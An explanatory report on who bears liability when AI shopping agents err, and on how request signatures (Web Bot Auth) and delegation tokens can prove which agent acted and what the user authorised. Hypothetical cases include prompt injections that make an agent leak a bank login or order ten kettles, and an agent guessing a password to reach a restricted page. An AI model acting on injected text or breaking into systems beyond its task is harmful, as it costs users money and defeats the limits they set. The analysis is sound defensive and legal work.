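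Who pays after a prompt injection depends on what the planted text makes the AI agent do. If the agent reveals the user's bank login and a thief uses it, the user should be protected, because the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) treats transfers made with stolen or fraudulently obtained credentials as unauthorized. If the planted text instead makes the agent order ten kettles, no stranger has used the credentials, so the user is treated like anyone else whose agent bought too much.

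### Can a user intend what the agent chose?

Contract law often binds people to things they did not intend, because the other side needs to be able to rely on what they appear to have agreed to. By contrast, crimes such as unauthorized access under the CFAA require intent. Wu argues that AI systems do not have intentions as humans do, so the intent must belong to a person, and he would look for it in the user who gave the agent the task.

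Treating the agent as the user works when the agent does what the user asked, since someone who sends an agent to a shop intends to enter the shop. It works less well when the agent chooses an unlawful method. Suppose the user asks for a kettle "at the best price you can get" and the agent guesses a password to reach the staff discount page. The user did not intend the agent to break in, and asking for a low price does not prove otherwise. The provider may not have intended it either. The law could then leave nobody guilty of an act that would have been a crime if a person had done it.

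Shumaker expects that courts will have to decide whose knowledge and intent count under statutes like this. When UNCITRAL prepared its model law, its members considered a rule for contracts that would have based a person's state of mind on the system's design and how that person used it, but they decided to leave the matter to judges.

The more a user knows, the greater their risk. If the AI agent reports that the shop has closed the user's account and asks whether to log in through a friend's, a user who replies "yes" has personally made that choice. An ordinary shopper with a valid account, whom the Ninth Circuit wanted to protect, faces little risk.

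Schwarz sees another danger for users in the Ryanair case, where the court accepted that a company could be liable under the CFAA for directing others to violate it. He thinks the same theory applies to a user who directs an AI agent. The comparison works best for a remote agent, because its provider is a company that can itself break the law. Even then, asking an agent to buy a kettle is not the same as directing it to access a computer without authorization.

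Treating the agent as a tool exposes the user to less liability in negligence than in contract. A user is not automatically careless because their software malfunctioned, just as a driver is not automatically liable when the brakes fail without warning. If the provider is instead an independent company doing a job for the user, the user is generally no more responsible for its carelessness than a homeowner is for a plumber's. A user who lets an agent keep posting messages after learning that it invents accusations would be much more exposed to liability. Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred people who develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care.

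### Suing the provider

The user with ten kettles has lost money but suffered no injury, which is a serious obstacle to a negligence claim. Most US states generally do not allow people to recover purely financial losses from someone who was merely careless, and leave such losses to contract law. The result would be different if the AI agent had used a smart-home website to switch on an empty kettle and burned down the kitchen.

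Product liability has a similar limit. A person hurt by a defective product can often recover damages from its maker without proving carelessness, but US courts disagree about whether software is a product. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims about the design of a chatbot app to proceed. That case concerned a teenager's death, so it offers little guidance on a financial loss like the $360 spent on unwanted kettles.

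The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was negligent. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company cannot exclude this liability in its terms.

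The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. An AI agent that deleted a user's family photographs while tidying an online account could therefore make its provider liable. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not make the provider liable if the agent ordered nine extra kettles.

Some statutes apply more directly to software companies. In Mobley v. Workday, a job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when employers used it to reject candidates. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that the company itself, not its software, was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to Workday. The ruling rested on anti-discrimination statutes that cover an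 employer's agents, and the judge did not find that any discrimination had taken place. The decision shows that a company cannot always avoid responsibility by describing itself as a supplier of tools, but it doesn't create a general duty toward shoppers.

For most disappointed users, the provider's terms will matter more than any of these cases. Proskauer found that the terms for early AI agent devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the product did. They also required users to indemnify the provider, meaning cover its costs if someone else brought a claim over their use. A court may refuse to enforce terms that are hidden or grossly unfair, and consumer law forbids some disclaimers. Competition might also produce better terms. In 2023, major AI companies began promising to protect customers against copyright claims over their models' output.

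### Does calling the agent "the user" shift the risk?

The statutes on automated contracts put any loss from an AI agent's purchase on the user first, and the payment rules often leave it there. Most of this would happen even if a court treated the agent's visit as the provider's, because the order would still come through the user's account and the shop would still charge the user's card. This weakens the objection that treating an agent as its user moves the risk from the companies that build it to the consumers who buy with it.

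The loss stays with the user largely because it is hard to pass on. Few people will sue over $360, particularly if the provider's terms disclaim responsibility and tort law does not cover the loss. UNCITRAL's model law treats whose action it was and who is liable as separate questions, but UNCITRAL accepts that answering the first is ordinarily a step toward answering the second. The objection would be correct if a court decided whose action it was and did not go on to consider who is liable.

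Describing an AI agent as a tool can also help the user. A company that defends itself by calling its agent mere software, as Perplexity did, will find it harder to deny that it sells a product. If a provider instead claims the user's right of access on the grounds that it is the user's legal agent, it takes on duties of loyalty and care. Users would do worst if providers could call themselves toolmakers when accused of disloyalty and service companies when accused of selling a defective product.

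Disputed credit card charges also shift some of the risk to shops. Goodwin notes that large merchants can use contracts to pass this risk on to the company that runs the payment agent, while smaller ones often lack the bargaining power. The provider could prevent many of these losses at little cost by having its software ask the user before it buys ten of the same item. Visa already requires companies that offer payments by AI agent to verify the user's instruction, enforce the user's limits and keep records. Following those rules will probably protect a provider from Visa's fines, but it does not stop a user from claiming the $360.

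## How can an agent prove which software it is?

A shop that blames a provider for an unwanted order first has to show that the provider's software placed it. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves in the user-agent string, but anyone can put a false name there. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, offers better evidence by having the agent sign its requests with a cryptographic key. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, sets out the current draft.

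### Names, addresses and reverse lookups

A user-agent string is an awkward way to identify even an honest agent. An agent built on Chrome may need to send Chrome's string for pages to display properly, and must then identify itself some other way.

A list of network addresses is harder to fake. The shop's server replies to the address a request came from, so an impostor who gave Google's address would never receive the page. But the list shows only which computers sent the request. Many providers rent their computers from a cloud company, which may share the same addresses among several customers or reassign them later. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes such lists as out of date within a week. A provider can buy its own addresses, but they are expensive and may have a bad reputation from an earlier owner.

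Sites can also do a reverse lookup, which finds the domain name listed for an IP address. Whoever controls the address could list a false name, so a careful site also checks that the name leads back to the same address. If it does, the site knows whose network sent the request, but often not which program did. For a local agent, the lookup identifies only the user's home internet provider.

A provider could instead give sites a password for its agent, but it would need an arrangement with every site its users might visit. If it used the same password everywhere, any site could impersonate the agent on the others.

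### Signing a request for a kettle

Public-key signatures avoid this problem. The provider generates a pair of linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. A formula combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits the message. If one character of the message changes, the check fails. Without the private key, it is practically impossible to produce a signature that passes, so a site can check the agent's signatures without being able to impersonate the agent.

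In Web Bot Auth, the signed message is part of a web request. RFC 9421, an IETF standard from 2024, specifies how to sign chosen parts of a request instead of the whole, because companies that pass requests along may have good reasons to change the other parts.

Suppose a provider runs a remote agent under the domain agent.example. It publishes its public key there in a key directory, a small file at a fixed path where any site can look for it. At noon UTC on December 5, 2026, the agent opens the page for the steel kettle by sending this request, with the long values shortened:

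```
GET /kettles/steel HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 ... Chrome/...
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796472000;expires=1796472060;
    keyid="k3Tq...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Zm9y...:
```

| Part of the request | What it means |
|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | The domain where the provider publishes its keys |
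| The list in parentheses | The parts the agent has signed: the method (`GET`), the shop's domain, the path of the page, and the `Signature-Agent` value |
| `created` and `expires` | The signature dates from noon and is valid for 60 seconds (both times count seconds since the start of 1970) |
| `keyid` | A fingerprint of the public key, in case the directory lists several |
| `tag` | A label that marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature |
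| `Signature` | The signature itself |

The shop's server, or a network company in front of it, fetches the key directory from agent.example unless it has a recent copy. It picks the key that matches the fingerprint, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and checks the signature against that text. It also checks the time window and the tag. If every check passes, the shop follows its own policy for agent.example and may admit the agent, limit how quickly it can make requests, or block it.

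The shop has to record which domain each key came from. Otherwise an impostor could publish a key on its own domain, wait for the shop to save it, and then use it to sign requests that name chatgpt.com. A shop that looked up the key by its fingerprint alone would find a match and credit the visit to OpenAI. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the domain and the key together.

The details of checking a signature are easy to get wrong. SeatGeek, a ticket seller, wrote its own code to check ChatGPT's agent and had to fix errors in it, such as a second pair of quotation marks around the `Signature-Agent` value. The programmer Simon Willison recorded one of that agent's requests in August 2025. The request had an ordinary Chrome user-agent string, so only the signature headers distinguished it from a request sent by a person's browser. The signature was valid for exactly an hour.

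### If someone copies the request

A dishonest website that receives a signed visit might forward the signature to the shop to impersonate the agent. This fails because the agent signed the dishonest site's domain, so the signature doesn't match when the shop rebuilds the text with its own domain. Copying the kettle request and sending it to the shop an hour later also fails, because the signature expired at one minute past noon. The copier can't extend the deadline, since the agent signed the times too.

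An exact copy of a request that reaches the shop within the minute would still pass, unless the shop also requires a one-time number in each request and rejects repeats. That check is optional. Rijo reports that Cloudflare doesn't perform it and so advises agents to keep signatures valid for only about a minute. The draft recommends a maximum of 24 hours. Web requests are normally encrypted, so a stranger on the network could not easily copy one, but a company that decrypts traffic for the shop could.

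How much a signature protects depends on what the agent signs. The draft requires the agent to sign little more than the shop's domain. If the agent signs only that and the `Signature-Agent` value, anyone who obtains the signature can use it for any page on the shop's site until it expires.

A more serious gap for purchases is that the signature may not cover the body of the request, where a checkout form usually puts the quantity. To cover the body, the agent must add and sign a digest, a short code computed from the body's contents. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. In the dispute over ten kettles, a shop with a valid signature on the checkout request could show that the provider's agent submitted an order, but without a signed digest it could not use the signature to show that the order was for ten kettles rather than one.

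The shop would also have to save the public key along with the request, because providers replace their keys from time to time and delete the old ones from the directory. Without the key, the shop might be unable to prove a year later who signed the request. If Cloudflare checked the signature and passed on only the result, the shop's only evidence of the signature would be Cloudflare's report.

### What a valid signature proves

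A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at agent.example signed those parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, a site can't tell from the signature who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone has permitted what it is trying to do. Anyone can register a respectable-sounding domain and publish a key there. The signature mainly lets the shop recognize a visitor it has dealt with before. An agent with a bad record can avoid being recognized by moving to a new domain.

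The signature also doesn't prove that a user asked for anything. A provider that collects prices for its own database could sign those requests with the same key it uses for customers' tasks. The draft recommends separate keys for separate agents, but a shop can't tell whether a provider follows this advice. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, an entry in its public directory, labels the agent's access "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. The label applies to the agent in general, so it isn't evidence that a user requested a particular visit.

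The "web-bot-auth" tag describes the kind of signature, not the agent's purpose. An agent may add a statement of purpose and sign that too, but as with the declarations in Chowdhury's terms.txt proposal, the signature doesn't make the statement true.

The software can also misbehave while its signatures remain valid. If a prompt injection makes an agent order ten kettles instead of one, the agent still signs its requests in the same way. In *Intent, Not Identity*, Reyzelman (2026) compares the identity layer to knowing who is knocking at the door, which doesn't settle whether to open it.

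A signature therefore helps with disclosure, one of the three questions about the kettle, but it discloses only the software. It might also serve as evidence on access, since a provider would find it hard to disown a request signed on its own servers. For a remote agent, though, the network address usually points to the provider anyway.

### An unfinished standard already in use

The IETF formed a working group on Web Bot Auth in October 2025. The group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, covers AI agents that act for end users but excludes authenticating those users. It also excludes rating bots or defining a vocabulary for their intent, so several of the limits above are deliberate.

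Progress has been slow. At a meeting in November 2025, the engineers Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell objected to the initial documents and asked the group to define the problem first, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). The charter called for finished specifications to be sent for approval in April 2026, but the group adopted the main protocol as a working document only on September 1. That draft expires in March 2027 unless someone revises it.

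Companies have already begun signing and checking agents' requests. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a help page for site operators, the browser that ChatGPT Work runs in the cloud signs its requests as chatgpt.com, so a website can verify that it belongs to OpenAI. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel check these signatures automatically for the sites they serve. At launch, however, this browser could not log in to websites or complete payments, according to the same page.

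Google is more cautious. Its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that Google signs only some of Google-Agent's requests, under the name agent.bot.goog, and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS lookups and user-agent strings. Where speed matters, it suggests sending the page first, checking the signature afterward, and taking any failure into account when handling the sender's later requests. That is reasonable for a product page but not for a checkout.

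Meta appears to have started signing some of its agent's requests in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome noticed signatures on some requests from Muse and from one of Meta's crawlers, beginning around October 12. This was about three weeks after Amazon blocked Muse, complaining in part that it did not identify itself. Meta did not announce the change, and Segura found signatures on only a relatively small number of its requests. Since Muse sent most of the AI agent traffic that HUMAN measured that month, most agent visits were probably still unsigned.

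### When the key sits on the user's laptop

OpenAI and Google can keep their private keys on their own servers, but a local agent runs on the user's device, where a provider can't keep anything secret for long. If every copy of the software contained the same private key, one user could extract it, and anyone who obtained it could sign as the provider.

The provider could give each copy its own key. Its directory might then have to list millions of keys, but Meunier and Major advise sites to limit how many they will accept from one directory. A separate key for each laptop would also let every site the agent visits recognize the same household. The draft warns against tying keys to individuals for this reason and suggests that a key represent a company, a role or a product.

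The software could instead ask the provider's server to sign each request before the laptop sends it. The private key would be safer on the server, but the server would need a way to tell the provider's software from a program imitating it. The provider would also learn which sites its users' agents visit, and perhaps which pages.

This arrangement could also create a legal risk. In Amazon's case, the Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon. A provider that signs requests but doesn't send them might still be able to argue the same. But the panel did not decide how much control over an AI agent would make the provider the one who enters the site, and a site could argue that a company that approves every request has a great deal of control. The ruling gives the provider of a local agent some reason to avoid the most practical way of signing.

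For now, sites should expect many local agents to arrive without a signature. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, warns that some agents may be indistinguishable from the customer whose browser they use. People's browsers don't sign requests either, so a site that sees no signature has "learned nothing about the sender" (Meunier and Major).

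### Agents that no company runs

Some agents have no provider in the usual sense. OpenClaw, for example, is open-source software that people run on their own machines. Its users can change the code, and no company can vouch for each copy.

A user with a domain can publish a key there. In the draft's example, Alice's agent signs as agent.alice.example. The shop can verify this signature as easily as OpenAI's, but it has probably never heard of Alice. She also gives up more privacy than a ChatGPT user, because her domain identifies her wherever her agent goes. *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* (Singh, 2026) proposes hosted directories, which could help people without a domain, but a shop would still have to decide whether to trust the host.

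Alice could instead rent a remote browser from a company that signs its traffic. Amazon offers such a service, Bedrock AgentCore, for companies that build agents. According to Rijo, the service signs requests with its own key, and keys for individual customers are only planned. A shop can therefore tell that a request came from Amazon's service but not whose agent was using it.

The draft allows both parties to sign. Alice's agent signs the request, and the browser company then signs both the request and the agent's signature. The shop can check each signature separately. Together they show that the browser company forwarded a request signed by Alice's agent, but not that the agent had authorized the company to act for it.

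*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) instead proposes letting sites separate wanted from unwanted traffic without tying any request to a particular sender. The IETF (2026) agenda for the group's July meeting gave the proposal 40 minutes, the same as the signature protocol. Alice might well prefer this approach, but a shop that received an unwanted order from an anonymous agent would find it harder to learn whose software was responsible.

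### Stolen keys

If a thief copies a provider's private key, every signature the thief makes with it is valid. The provider can remove the matching public key from its directory, but a site that has saved a copy of the directory will accept signatures from the stolen key until it refreshes that copy. The draft's sample directory lets sites keep a copy for 24 hours. Short signature lifetimes limit how long a copied request can be reused, but they do little against a thief who has the key and can keep signing new requests.

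Meunier and Major define no way to revoke a key at once, and the protocol gives a provider no way to warn the sites that rely on it. Sites could refresh their saved keys more often, but this would increase traffic and make them more dependent on the provider's server. The draft tells sites to keep their saved keys when a directory is unreachable, so that a provider's outage doesn't make all its agents unrecognizable. A shop that learns a key has been stolen can block the domain, but this also turns away customers who use the real agent.

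Web Bot Auth can therefore make impersonation much rarer without ruling it out. A provider accused of sending the ten-kettle order could claim a thief had signed it. A court would presumably want evidence of theft, such as a sudden change of keys or complaints from other sites at about the same time.

### Who decides which keys count

Anybody can publish a key, so a site needs a way to decide which signers deserve access. Every site could keep its own list, but many will rely on the company that filters their traffic, often Cloudflare.

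Cloudflare requires an agent's operator to register its key directory before it treats the agent's traffic as verified. In 2025 it added a category of "signed agents" because, as Lee explains in *The age of agents*, bots no longer take directions only from their owners. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* criticizes this system as centralized. An operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic to qualify, and Cloudflare removes agents that stop sending traffic. The article accepts that this is quality control for Cloudflare's customers but also calls it gatekeeping.

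Both descriptions seem fair. A shop can't investigate every unfamiliar domain, and a list that admitted everyone would be useless. But a volume threshold works against newcomers, who may struggle to build traffic while sites refuse them for being unknown. It excludes Alice almost by definition, however well her agent behaves. Browserbase, which provides cloud browsers for AI agents, compares a signed identity to a passport, which is useful only where somebody accepts it.

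Being on the list doesn't guarantee admission either. According to Chowdhury, Cloudflare no longer admits verified bots by default, and it can withdraw verified status from bots that violate a site's stated preferences about the use of its content. This gives Cloudflare a penalty that the protocol lacks and considerable power over which agents can work on the web.

A separate proposal could spread that power more widely. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) describes a common format for lists of key directories, and a card on which an operator can give information about its agent. Anyone could publish such a list, so a retailers' association or a consumer group might maintain one for shops that don't want to depend on Cloudflare's. The publisher would still have to decide whether to include Alice.

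## How can an agent prove that a user sent it?

A valid Web Bot Auth signature identifies the provider whose software is visiting a shop, but the provider could use the same key for a customer's errand and for its own price checks. Proof that a user sent the AI agent therefore has to come from the user. An agent that shops inside an account usually has only the user's password or session cookie, which does not by itself prove that the user sent the agent.

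### What a borrowed login leaves out

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to buy one kettle for at most $50, and the agent works in the user's logged-in account. The shop identifies the account by a cookie, which doesn't show who or what is clicking and doesn't include the user's limits. The shop therefore treats the agent as authorized to do anything the customer may do, including ordering extra kettles or changing the delivery address.

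*AI Identity* (2026) calls it impersonation when an agent logs in with its user's credentials, and argues that this destroys accountability. It can also mislead a site about what its visitor can do. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor's AI agent that logs in to a medical portal as the doctor. The portal gives it a patient's full record, including a video that the agent cannot process, so the agent suggests a diagnosis from the text alone. If the login had identified the visitor as a text-only agent, the portal could have asked for a person to watch the video.

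### Lending access without the password

OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets people give one service limited access to their account at another. Suppose a traveler wants a calendar service to read their bookings from an airline. The calendar sends the traveler to the airline's site, where they log in and approve the request. The airline then gives the calendar an access token, a string of characters that the calendar attaches to later requests. The calendar never receives the password, and its token may let it read bookings but not cancel them. The token can keep working while the traveler is offline, and the airline can revoke it without changing the traveler's login.

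An AI agent could use OAuth, which lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. According to *AIP* (2026), MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, has adopted a version of OAuth. But OAuth helps only where a site supports it, and the permissions are often broad, such as "place orders", though extensions allow more detail. Even with extensions, *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out, these mechanisms set a program's permissions when they issue an access token and don't take account of what the program has done since. A program with permission to buy a kettle might buy a second one the next day.

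South and colleagues build on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, the extension behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons. In their design, the user logs in to an identity service, which vouches for users to other sites, and registers the AI agent there. The agent then carries three signed records:

- The user's ID token identifies the user, as in an ordinary login of this kind.
- The agent-ID token identifies the software and can list its abilities and limitations.
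- The delegation token, which the user signs, permits this agent to act for this user. It sets out the limits and an expiry time, and can give an address where sites can check whether the user has withdrawn it.

The delegation token contains a hash of each of the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different user or agent. A site checks the signatures and hashes before it lets the agent act.

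An AI company could run the identity service itself without changing anything its users see, but each site the agent visits would then have to trust that one company to vouch for both the software and the person.

### Turning a request into limits

Most people would rather write "get me a decent kettle for under $50 before tonight" than fill in a form. South and colleagues propose having an AI model translate such requests into precise rules for the user to review. In their example, a user allows an agent to work in the "projectAlpha" folders but not in any financial ones. The model turns this into a list that explicitly excludes "financials2023". Ordinary software enforces the list, so the agent can't open that folder even if a prompt injection makes it try.

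The method works better for limiting access to folders than for limiting purchases. South and colleagues prefer to restrict which resources an agent can use, such as files and websites, because software can list them, whereas tasks are often open-ended. But an agent with access to a shop's checkout could buy a toaster instead of a kettle. To prevent that, the token needs the kettle's item number, which the user probably doesn't know when they make the request. The agent could find a kettle first and ask the user to approve it, but this would interrupt them.

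No rule captures "decent" either. *CAPMAS* (2026), a system for delegating permissions among AI agents, treats perfect translation of requests into permissions as unattainable, because no finite list of permissions covers everything people might ask for. Instead, it retrieves the permissions that most closely match the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also treats it as an open question how to describe a task precisely enough for software while keeping the description understandable to users.

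The user's review should catch a bad translation, but people who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them. Prompt injection can also affect the translation, for example by changing the limit from $50 to $500. South and colleagues left it to future work to test how reliably models translate such requests.

Their proposal dates from January 2025, and there is still no common standard. *Agent Authorization Envelope* (2026), a draft in the IETF's public archive, combines a mandate, its constraints and its period of validity in one signed credential. Another IETF draft adapts existing parts of OAuth for the same purpose. Anyone can submit such a draft, so neither is evidence that the IETF supports the idea. Web Bot Auth doesn't cover delegation, though Chowdhury includes it in terms.txt.

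### A token for one kettle

Suppose that at noon the user approves this delegation token, written here in plain words with the long values shortened:

```
User:       7f3a... (a pseudonym from id.example)
Agent key:  k3Tq...
May buy:    1 of item KS-40, steel kettle
Shop:       shop.example
Total:      at most $50.00
Expires:    18:00 today
Status:     id.example/status/881
Signature:  Zm9y... (made with the user's key)
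```

The agent key is a public key, and the agent must sign its order with the matching private key, so someone who copies only the token can't use it. This also suits local agents, because each user's copy of the software can have its own key. A user who extracts that key can only use it to spend their own money.

If the kettle costs $40, the shop checks both signatures, the item, the quantity, the total and the time, and asks id.example whether the token is still valid. All the checks pass, so the shop accepts the order and marks the token as used. If it didn't mark the token, the agent could buy a second kettle with it, because each order on its own would be within the limits. If shipping adds $12, the total is $52 and the shop refuses the order.

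If the price is $60, the shop refuses the purchase, even though the user's saved card would have covered it. The agent has to ask the user for a new token. It can't persuade the shop to ignore the token's limit, because ordinary code compares the price with the limit.

After 18:00, the shop refuses orders at any price. It also needs a rule for an order that arrives at 17:59 but whose payment clears at 18:01.

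At 15:00 the user finds an old kettle and withdraws the token. If the agent orders at 15:10, a shop that asks id.example whether the token is still valid will refuse the order, but a shop that checks only the signatures and expiry time will accept it, because the token itself hasn't changed. Asking every time is safer, but it shows id.example where the agent is shopping, and the shop has to decide what to do when id.example is offline. Withdrawing the token doesn't undo an order that the shop has already accepted.

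If the agent passes the job to a second agent that specializes in kitchenware, the second agent can't use the token because it doesn't have the first agent's private key. If the first agent shared its key, the shop couldn't tell the two apart, which would bring back the problem with shared passwords.

The first agent can instead sign a new token that names the second agent's key and sets the same or tighter limits, such as $45 and 17:00. The shop receives both tokens and checks that the second stays within the first one's limits. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes such a system. It works back from the last token to the original, checking each token's signature and limits and whether anyone has revoked it. A second token for $60 would be invalid, and revoking the user's original token would also disable the second agent.

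Delegation through a chain of agents is less settled than delegation to a single agent. An OAuth extension called token exchange can record who passed a task to whom, but as *Bounded Agents* explains, it does not itself reduce the authority passed on at each step. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that would let every site along the chain trace it back to the user.

### What the payment companies sign

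The payment industry has strong reasons to work on this problem, because somebody loses money when a purchase is disputed. Its three best-known designs differ mainly in whether the user signs anything.

Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the AI agent signs its request to the shop, which checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the shop uses the agent's public key to check that the request is authentic and unaltered. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* says the agent also sends its purpose, whether its user already has an account with the shop, and optional payment details. According to an integration guide from the Legal Context Protocol, a separate project, the agent signs the consumer and payment details with the same key as the request. If so, the shop receives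 a statement about the user from an approved agent, but no signature from the user.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible", so the user approves purchases on a "trusted surface", a screen that no AI model controls, such as a phone's wallet app. A user who is present approves the exact order, while one who will be away approves limits in advance, and the agent later signs an order that has to fit them. The shop signs its offer before the purchase and a receipt afterward.

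AP2 splits the authorization into two mandates. The shop receives a checkout mandate covering the items and permitted merchants, and the companies that handle the payment receive a payment mandate with the spending limit. If the checkout mandate allowed one kettle, an order for ten would fail the shop's check.

The signature may not be the user's, however, because AP2 also lets the agent's provider show the user the limits and then sign with its own key. A shop that accepts this is relying on the provider's word that the user agreed. AP2's documentation is also inconsistent about amounts. It defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, yet one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. The $50 limit should be written as 5000, but a program expecting dollars would read that as permission to spend $5,000.

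Mastercard's Agent Pay registers AI agents and gives them special card credentials, according to the Legal Context Protocol. In March 2026, Fourez (2026) announced in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that Mastercard would add Verifiable Intent, a record of the user's authorization that it developed with Google. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes three layers of signatures. The company that supplies the card credential vouches for a key on the user's device, the device signs the user's limits, and the agent signs the final order and payment. Software enforces limits on the amount and the merchant, but treats descriptions such as brand, color and size as background information. If a user asked for a steel kettle and only the description distinguished it from a black one, the agent could therefore buy the black one and still pass the checks.

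| System | Who signs what | What a shop could show in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent signs its request and, reportedly, the consumer and payment details | An approved agent sent this request |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | The user's device signs the limits; the agent signs the order and payment | The order fit limits approved on the user's device |
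| Google's AP2 | The shop signs its offer and receipt; the user or provider signs the limits or the exact order; an agent acting alone signs the final order | The order matched the shop's offer and the approved limits |

If a customer denies asking for a kettle, a shop that uses AP2 has good evidence against them. The shop holds the checkout mandate and receipt, the payment companies hold their own mandate and receipt, and a shared hash connects the two sets. The same records could count against the shop if it shipped ten kettles on a mandate for one, because they would show that it had reason to know the order was a mistake.

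AP2 and Verifiable Intent both leave the rules for deciding disputes to others, so a shop with perfect records still can't be sure of keeping the $400. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. Its list of checks for merchants doesn't include revocation, but it recommends instead that a user's advance approval last only as long as the agent needs to finish the task.

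In April 2026 Google and Mastercard gave AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that two new groups at the alliance will work on standards for AI agents. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, sees the designs as complementary, with AP2 defining how companies communicate a user's consent and Verifiable Intent defining how they prove it. As of July 28, Lumar (2026), which assesses websites' readiness for AI agents, knew of no verified use of AP2 in production by outside companies.

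### Proving there is a user without naming them

Detailed tokens can reveal a lot about the user. The kettle token shows the shop that its customer would pay $50 for a $40 kettle. A shop that adjusts its prices could exploit this. AP2's split mandates reduce the risk because the shop doesn't need to see the spending limit, though a shop that processes its own payments might see it anyway.

AP2 also uses selective disclosure. Suppose the user approves three shops. The signed mandate contains a hash of each shop's entry, with random characters mixed in so that nobody can guess the entry from its hash. The agent reveals only the entry for the shop it is visiting. That shop can confirm that it is on the list but can't see which other shops are.

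A token can also hide the user's name. In Chowdhury's design, the identity service gives the user a different pseudonym at each site. A newspaper can tell that an agent works for a subscriber without learning which one, and two newspapers can't match their readers by comparing pseudonyms. This gives little privacy to someone buying a kettle, since the shop needs a delivery address. The identity service may still be able to link each pseudonym to a user. South and colleagues warn that such services could track a user's agents across the web, and note that credentials that don't need a central service for each check would reduce this risk.

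Personhood credentials let someone prove that they are a real person without revealing who they are. In a typical design, an issuer such as a government office checks each applicant and gives each person only one credential. The holder can then prove cryptographically to a site that they have a valid credential without showing which one. The site can still recognize the same holder on a return visit, so one person can't easily pose as many people.

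South and colleagues suggest combining personhood credentials with delegation tokens, so that online spaces meant for people could admit AI agents that act for a verified person. The token is necessary because a personhood credential alone doesn't show that its holder approved a particular task. The holder may have lent or sold it to someone else.

Each step toward anonymity makes the user harder to find if the agent does harm. A shop that knows its customer's name can contact them. A site that has only a pseudonym can block it and may be able to get the name from the identity service, perhaps with a court order, if the service kept the record. With a personhood credential that even the issuer can't link to its uses, there may be no record to obtain. The site can still block the holder, but another site wouldn't recognize them. That much anonymity seems reasonable for an agent that only reads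 the news, but not for one that can move money.

### What no token can show

A valid delegation token shows that someone with access to the signing key approved certain limits. That person could be a child who knows the phone's passcode. Even if the user signed, the token doesn't show that they read the limits or understood that "at most $50" included shipping.

A token also cannot show that nobody misled the agent. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues write that these protocols sign the transaction "and not the decision that led to it". Suppose the user allows any kettle under $50, and a planted review steers the agent from a good one at $35 to a bad one at $49. The order would still pass every check, as it would if the provider had favored the $49 kettle for a commission.

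AP2 limits the damage an agent can do. This works well when the agent is buying a kettle, where the worst outcome is a wasted $50. But a user who approves $5,000 for "a nice vacation" gives the agent far more room to choose badly, and the token will prove that the user authorized whatever the agent books.

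## Should agents have to identify themselves, and sites have to admit them?

A shop learns far more about a visitor from a signed request and a delegation token than from a cookie alone. But US law has no general requirement that AI agents present either one, and a shop can usually refuse an agent that presents both. Site operators want agents to identify themselves and want to keep the right to refuse them. Providers and digital rights groups want users to be free to choose their software, and worry that sites will turn away any agent that identifies itself.

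### The customer behind the agent

Bryan Becker makes the site operators' case in Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026). He treats a remote agent as an intermediary because the site sees the agent and not the user. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Becker lists 14 resulting problems, including disputed purchases, abused passwords and articles whose ads go unseen because nobody visits the page, and argues that websites bear the cost of nearly all of them.

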